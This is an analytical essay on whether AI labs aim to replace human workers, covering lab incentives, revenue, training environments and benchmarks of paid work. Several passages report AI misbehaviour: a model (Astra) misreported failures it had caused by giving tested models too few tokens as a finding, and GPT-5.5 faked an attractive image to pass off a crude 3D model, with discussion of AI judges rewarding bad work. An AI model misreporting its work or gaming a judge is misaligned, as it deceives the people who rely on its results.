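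Acemoglu and his co-authors blame the shortage of pro-worker AI partly on the companies that buy it. Suppose a firm earns $10 million from a product and pays $4 million to skilled workers who are hard to replace, leaving $6 million for its owners. It then automates their work badly. Revenue falls to $9.5 million, but labour and machines now cost only $2 million, so the owners get $1.5 million more than before even though the firm produces less of value. Developers build what such firms will pay for and get better at building and selling it, which makes it harder to change course.

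The last cause the paper gives is a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Acemoglu and his co-authors take AGI to mean machines that exceed all human capabilities, and think that researchers who treat this as the highest goal will neglect tools that need a human partner. This argument is about intention, but it is ambiguous between wanting to build a machine that can do everything a person can do and wanting employers to use it instead of people. AI researchers wanted to match human thought in the 1950s, long before anyone would pay them to cut labor costs.

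The evidence for the general direction of AI is also thin. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, a summary of the paper, calls that evidence anecdotal. Nobody has measured the share of AI investment that goes into automation, and any measurement would depend heavily on how one classified tools such as the programmer's assistant.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) describe AGI as a vague term that helps technology executives attract money and avoid accountability. They call claims about it "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that a politician who believes AGI will soon solve homelessness or climate change has less reason to pay for ordinary solutions, and that a government that believes there is a race to AGI has less reason to regulate the companies. They also cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that AI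 would "crash wages" and make consumer goods almost free.

Hanna and Bender's argument is strongest as an account of how people use the term. A promise of AGI is hard to break if it has no definition or deadline, and the declarations of September 2026 did not include a definition. But Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words, and this no longer fits systems that operate computers and prove theorems. Their accusation is also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's. If AGI is mainly a story for raising money, the labs may not be seriously trying to build a replacement for everyone. An employer could still dismiss people because it believed the story, but that would be evidence of the employer's beliefs rather than the labs' aims.

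### What the labs intend

Some people in the industry say openly that they want to automate everything. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, has made the full automation of work its goal. Two of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, also led the work that corrected the Chinchilla scaling formula. Read as a claim about intention, the claim is true of Mechanize, but Mechanize is a small supplier, and we can't infer from its goal what its customers want.

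Meta has come close to saying the same about its own offices. The Verge reported in April 2026 that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had told staff in a memo that the company was working towards a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" (quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*, 2026). Employees would direct the agents, review their work and help them improve. This is good evidence of intention because Bosworth was explaining a plan to employees rather than selling a product. He still described a workplace with people in it, though he didn't say how many.

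The formal aims of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to interpret. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it can outperform people at most paid work, a standard of capability that leaves open what happens to workers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects, who presumably include workers.

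Anthropic's leaders have unusual freedom to act on this. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to put profit above everything else. But the legal purpose is compatible with automating most jobs, if one believes that doing so would benefit humanity.

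The filing also points to a goal other than replacing customers' employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On this reading, the workers whose jobs Anthropic most wants to automate are its own researchers. Its motive would be speed, since it can hardly need to save on salaries when, by Mowshowitz's count, it has $131 billion in hand.

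Mathematics is the clearest example of work that has little to do with replacing anyone. OpenAI has used its models on open problems, but very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so a company that wanted to save employers money would choose almost any other work first. These projects may still serve a commercial purpose, since they are good publicity and a lab may hope that a model trained to reason about mathematics will also reason better about a customer's accounts. Outsiders can see the theorems, but they can't see how much the labs spent on them or what else the labs could have done with the computation.

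The labs expect many people to lose their jobs. Stout (2026) notes in *The billion-dollar justification* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said AI could replace 40% of jobs, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned of jobs disappearing across several industries. People who warn of job losses and keep building the systems that will cause them have at least accepted those losses. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the leading labs intend to build systems able to do most human work and know that this may put people out of work. It doesn't establish that putting people out of work is itself a goal of OpenAI or Anthropic.

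### What the labs are paid for

In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it needed a great deal of capital for computing, and that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI chose instead to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. It later built products anyway, so by its own 2019 reasoning, the need for money has changed its focus.

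An unusual condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed to know what would count as AGI.

| Date | Terms on AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft gets rights to technology that falls short of AGI |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion |
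| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts has to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| February 2026 | The companies say that the definition and process are unchanged |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technology |

The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, though it looks cynical as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had limited how much its early backers could earn, and the threshold kept it from declaring AGI and cutting off Microsoft before its systems could earn them that amount. The threshold also has no particular connection with replacing workers, since a very popular assistant with advertising could in principle reach it without any user losing their job.

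While the condition lasted, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. Microsoft (2026) now says OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. So Greg Brockman's statement in September that he thought OpenAI was "there" apparently did not trigger a clause worth billions.

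Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of who pays for AI. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September came from more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, who paid an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

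A customer that spends $2.2 million on AI will want either lower costs or more output. Suppose a law firm pays ten junior lawyers $100,000 a year each to review contracts, and five of them could do all the work with Claude's help. If the firm has no other contracts to review, it can dismiss five lawyers and save $500,000 a year, less the cost of the AI. If it has enough clients waiting, it can keep all ten and review twice as many contracts. Anthropic gets paid in both cases, and may earn more in the second because Claude reviews more contracts. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to make Claude do as much of the work as possible, but the firm decides whether to dismiss any lawyers.

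How a company charges affects this incentive. Traditional business software often has a fixed price per user, so the seller loses money when a customer dismisses an employee who uses it. A company that charges for the amount of work its models do doesn't have this reason to want its customers to keep their staff, and it earns more when agents take over tasks that people used to do.

Investors have an even stronger reason than customers to care about replacement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its potential market, meaning the revenue it would get if it captured the entire market, was worth more than $30 trillion a year. Anthropic reportedly based this figure on all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan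 that the market for products such as Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

The $30 trillion figure is nearly as large as the annual output of the US economy, and one analyst called it nonsense. Anthropic's sales in July came to about $65 billion at an annual rate, or roughly 0.2% of that figure. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat it as a mission statement and make their own forecasts. Even as a mission statement, the figure has to include wages, because companies' spending on software doesn't add up to $30 trillion. It doesn't have to assume that workers will lose their jobs, since a lawyer who uses Claude and keeps her job is also part of the market.

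Anthropic also needs a very large market to pay for its plans. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to about $800 billion in computing spending, or about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Scale therefore strengthens the incentive to automate, because a lab with commitments this large has to sell to almost every industry, while one that needed only a few small computers could live on research grants.

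Stout argues that the warnings about jobs are themselves a sales pitch. In his view, promising that people will work 20% faster isn't enough to justify billions in funding, so AI companies promise to transform the whole workforce. He points out that they are still hiring thousands of engineers, and that AI appeared in only 4.5% of layoff plans in 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, similarly argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into computing. ION Analytics says investors in Anthropic face the question of whether its market is limited to software or includes "whole services industries".

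Stout runs webAI, which has a commercial interest in a different kind of AI, controlled by the people and organisations that use it. He wrote in February 2026, before Anthropic's revenue grew so much, and Anthropic no longer needs a frightening story to show that it can sell something. The warnings bring publicity, but they also give voters and unions a reason to oppose the companies.

If executives exaggerate job losses to impress investors, as Stout argues, their warnings are poor evidence of what they intend. But the exaggeration would work only if investors were willing to pay more for a company that replaced labour. So if Stout is right, the case that labs intend to replace workers is weaker, but the case that they have an incentive to do so is stronger.

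The labs have a clear financial incentive to automate work that people now do, and a weaker one to have people dismissed. The incentive to automate doesn't obviously favour narrow machines. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that truly huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". A lab could replace one kind of clerk with a specialised program, but to win a large share of $30 trillion it would need a system that could learn or do almost any job.

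### What the labs train on

Companies now build imitation offices for AI agents. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Plato, a start-up that copies the software and tasks of customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. It pays professionals to recreate their own jobs. An AI lab can then let an agent practise by trial and error without touching real money or records. For example, an agent might have to refund a customer who was charged twice. Plato checks whether the right amount arrived and whether the agent followed the company's rules, so that the agent can't score well by cheating.

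Plato has raised only $19 million, some of it from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Others are spending much more. Micro1, which also supplies training for AI, said in October that it would spend $1 billion on data from companies to build similar environments.

Labs also pay for professionals to train their models. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In May the company put the total at more than $2 million a day. Token Runner describes doctors, lawyers and bankers who write tasks for models and grade the answers, typically for $20 to $200 an hour. Mercor's chief executive called this a natural evolution of human work on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Acemoglu replied on the same programme that the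 new jobs are few compared with the number of people AI will replace, and that this is "the whole point of automation".

Meta tried to collect such lessons from its own staff. In April it told American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on work computers, and that they could not opt out on a company laptop. Meta told The Verge that its models needed "real examples of how people actually use them", such as how someone moves through a dropdown menu. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. In June Meta paused it after finding that more people than intended could see some of the data, and the programme was still suspended on 11 September.

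Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would dismiss about 10% of its workforce. The dismissals came on 20 May, only a month after the recording started, so a model trained on the recordings could hardly have taken over those people's jobs. Accounts also conflict over whether Meta used the data to train any model. Still, the episode shows that a large AI company wanted detailed records of office work badly enough to anger its own employees.

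The labs pay a lot for work tasks to train their models on, but training a model on someone's work isn't the same as preparing to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, that learned from engineers' maintenance reports. It now drafts such reports for engineers to correct, reportedly halving the time they take. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker AI. The same reports could also have been used to develop a product meant to replace the engineers.

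Labs could also be training heavily on work tasks because their models adapt poorly. Dwarkesh Patel's argument about Excel applies to simulated offices too, since a system that learned as people do wouldn't need them. On this view, the labs would probably buy as much of this training material even if they only wanted to sell assistants.

The amount spent on these lessons doesn't measure how much they shape a model. At $4 million a day, Mercor pays its contractors about $370 million in three months. That is only 2% of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter, and Mercor has other customers too. But a lab can reuse a task many times in reinforcement learning. If a task cost $500 to write, the lab might spend far more than that on computation to train with it, and the task might influence the model more than a million pages of ordinary web text.

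Only the labs know how much computation they spend on office tasks compared with mathematics, science or games, which tasks they tried and abandoned, and whether improving a model's performance at a job made it better or worse at other things. Without this information, there is good evidence that work tasks are important in training, but the claim that they dominate it is unproven.

Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because programming is both a well-paid job and part of building AI models. If a lab spent half its reinforcement learning on writing and testing code, the exercises would teach skills useful for both, so they could be read as evidence that the lab wanted to replace workers or that it wanted to speed up AI research.

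## Whether skill at work and general ability come apart

The second premise of the aim claim is that training models to replace workers reduces their general capability. Nobody can observe how models would have turned out if labs had ignored office work, but the premise has a testable implication. If labs had given up generality for skill at work, their models should do better at paid work than at abstract tasks, but the models of 2026 mostly do worse at paid work.

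### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on real freelance work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought examples of work that most of them had already done, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. One project asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and think a reasonable client would accept it.

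These jobs took the professional a median of 11.5 hours. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs, or about six. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, reports that almost half of the failures in the early tests involved poor work, some of it "child-like", and more than a third involved unfinished work, such as videos that stopped too soon.

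By July 2026 the best rate was about six times higher.

| System | Result published | Spending limit per project | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | $30 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | $50 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | $50 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $150 | 15.8% |

Better models explain only part of the increase. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents tested in July had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. But Opus 4.8 had the same kind of harness as Fable 5 and got only about half its score. Fable 5's higher spending limit mostly made up for its higher price per token.

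News reports in July gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluation had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That rate means 35 successes, and if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have been 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so leaving them out probably didn't raise the rate much. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs have since listed 15.8% without explaining the change. That would fit 38 successes out of 240, including three of the 22 missing projects. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra.

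The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes jobs that involve talking to clients, jobs whose results take months to appear, and back-end programming, which their judging software couldn't display. Talking to clients is probably hard for models, but programming is one of their strengths, so it's unclear whether the exclusions make the automation rate too high or too low. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

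Each project also comes with everything the agent needs to complete it, so a failure can't be blamed on the agent not having spent six months getting to know the client. Dwarkesh Patel may well be right that models don't learn on the job, but that isn't why the models of July 2026 failed more than 80% of these projects.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its staff. In February 2026 Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried to hand over his own tasks to models, and they failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger attempt in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models tried 11 tasks in this attempt, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace,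 a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but Hong and colleagues report that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A partly correct result can be useless if the mistake affects something essential. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

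A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely meet all of them. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one meets them all about 1.3% of the time, and a model with a 90% chance does so about 35% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but a similar gap appears in a June test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements in that test, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If models keep improving steadily on single requirements, the share of finished work that an employer can use may therefore rise quite suddenly.

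In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so even the model with the highest general score wasn't good enough for these jobs.

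Epoch's way of choosing tasks also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks, even as they take over more of the organisation's work.

### Other tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, which tests separate tasks from many occupations rather than whole commissions, gives a more favourable picture. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were already close to human level on tasks such as writing, web searches and administration, but in the same paper the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. The two results are compatible, since a model that does some tasks well may still lack other skills that a whole project requires.

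Agents' Last Exam is much harder. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* describes a UC Berkeley study, apparently of this benchmark, in which models scored below 25% on professional tasks and averaged 2.6% on the hardest ones. The models included GPT-5.5, which scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. Choosing fields this way is sensible for comparing expensive models, but GDPx leaves out government and real estate, so we could learn little from a high score about the job prospects of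 estate agents.

### Why mathematics looks easier

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, which the newsletter Latent Space described as "completely saturating" the benchmark. It also did almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning. But it met only 65% of Epoch's requirements and didn't finish any task to an employee's standard. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the second premise were true.

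Some of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. A mathematics benchmark is scored by correct answers, Epoch's test by requirements met, and the Remote Labor Index by whole projects that a client would accept. Very few people could answer FrontierMath's hardest questions, whereas each freelance project has been completed by at least one professional. Scores of 97.6% in mathematics and 65% in office work therefore don't mean that Astra is one and a half times as good at mathematics. But mathematicians can use many of Astra's answers as they are, while Epoch's managers couldn't use any of its reports, and rescaling the scores wouldn't change that.

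Evidence from freelance projects is against another possible explanation, that real work takes longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Length may still matter within a field such as programming.

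Loose instructions explain more of the models' failures at work. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The examples came with no rule for how much information was too much, so the designer had to infer one. The model's failure was therefore partly a failure to learn from examples. Critics accuse the labs of neglecting this kind of adaptability, and its absence here made a model worse at paid work.

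Mathematics is also easier to check, so it's easier to train on. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Even if the AI judge recognised every good piece of work, about 65% of the work it accepted would have been bad. A lab that used such a judge for reinforcement learning would often reward bad work. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, and current agents are bad at using such software.

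This explanation fits the evidence best, and it makes the high mathematics scores weaker evidence of generality. A critic could say that mathematics is just another skill on which labs have trained models heavily. Results from games slightly support that objection. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs of the card game *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85%. On the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026, Astra won 35% and top players about 95%. These games are not part of anyone's job at Epoch, so models can be well below experts at abstract tasks as well as at work.

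The pattern also differs between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Programming is among the most valuable skills a lab can sell. If OpenAI had sacrificed general reasoning for commercial skill, its flagship, Astra, would be unlikely to lead in mathematics and trail in programming.

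None of this fully refutes the second premise, because models might have been even more general if labs had spent less on work tasks. Learning from experience is one ability that may have suffered. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models played the same complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from earlier attempts.

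GPT-4, released in 2023, already scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so later training on office tasks can't have removed it. A critic can only say that this training used money and researchers that might otherwise have produced the ability, and the test results can't show whether that happened.

### Whether the two aims conflict

The argument that skill at work and general ability don't conflict is that a complete replacement for a worker would have to handle the unfamiliar problems, new colleagues and unwritten rules that most jobs include. If Patel is right that people are valuable mainly because they improve on the job, a lab can't replace them without building a system that does the same. Labs would then have a profit motive to work on adaptability.

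The argument that skill at work and general ability can be separate starts from the fact that an employer can benefit from automating only part of a worker's job. Suppose ten analysts each spend 30% of their time making routine charts. A program that can only make those charts saves the equivalent of three analysts' work. If the firm has no other work for them, it can dismiss three people, although the program couldn't do any one analyst's whole job. A lab could earn a great deal by automating one such task after another without building anything that learns.

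Whether specialised training works depends on how often each task comes up. If it costs $1 million to train a model for a task that customers need ten million times a year, the training costs ten cents per use in the first year. If customers need it only 50 times a year, the training costs $20,000 per use, and a model that can work out the task from a page of instructions would be much cheaper. Specialised training is therefore a good way to automate common tasks, but impractical for the huge variety of rare ones.

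The two aims can conflict over next year's budget and still agree in the long run. A lab short of money might reasonably train on common tasks such as invoices first, but once it has covered those, further growth depends on rare tasks, which need adaptability. However, Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Customers with simple, repetitive work may prefer a cheaper, narrower model, so demand for the most capable models will come increasingly from fields such as materials science, where general ability is worth paying for.

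A system might also be general in this sense and still not replace most workers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business school professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but calls it "Jagged AGI" because it is still far behind people in some important areas. He also notes that computer tasks are only part of most jobs. A nurse's employer would still need the nurse even with the best possible model for writing notes.

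### How people use the models

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of how people use Claude. It counts an exchange as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. For example, asking Claude to translate a contract would usually be automation, while spending half an hour discussing how to word one clause would be augmentation. In the January 2026 edition, 52% of conversations in Claude's consumer app were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation was more common among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, making up 77% of their use in the September 2025 edition.

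The figures depend partly on what models can do and how businesses use them, so the first pair doesn't show that Anthropic wants to help workers, and the last doesn't show that it wants to replace them. People work with a model partly because they have to. If a model's report meets 65% of the requirements, someone has to find and fix the rest, and the index would probably count the exchange as augmentation even if the lab had wanted to automate the whole report. As models improve, users could shift towards automation even if the lab's aims stayed the same. Businesses also tend to connect a model to their software for the tasks they want to run unsupervised.

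The evidence on employment is mixed and rather old for such a fast-moving subject. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall, and the losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

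Both studies could be right. Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, which would hurt young workers long before it showed up in average earnings, and American firms may have reacted faster than Danish ones. Both studies also used data from before October 2025, when the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty. Their data can't show the effects of agents completing one in six, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, also presents as an open question for the economy.

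Better employment data still wouldn't show what the labs are optimising for. As with the law firm that buys Claude, job losses depend partly on how much work the firm has waiting, so an economist who saw only the payrolls couldn't tell whether a lab had built its model to replace people or to assist them.
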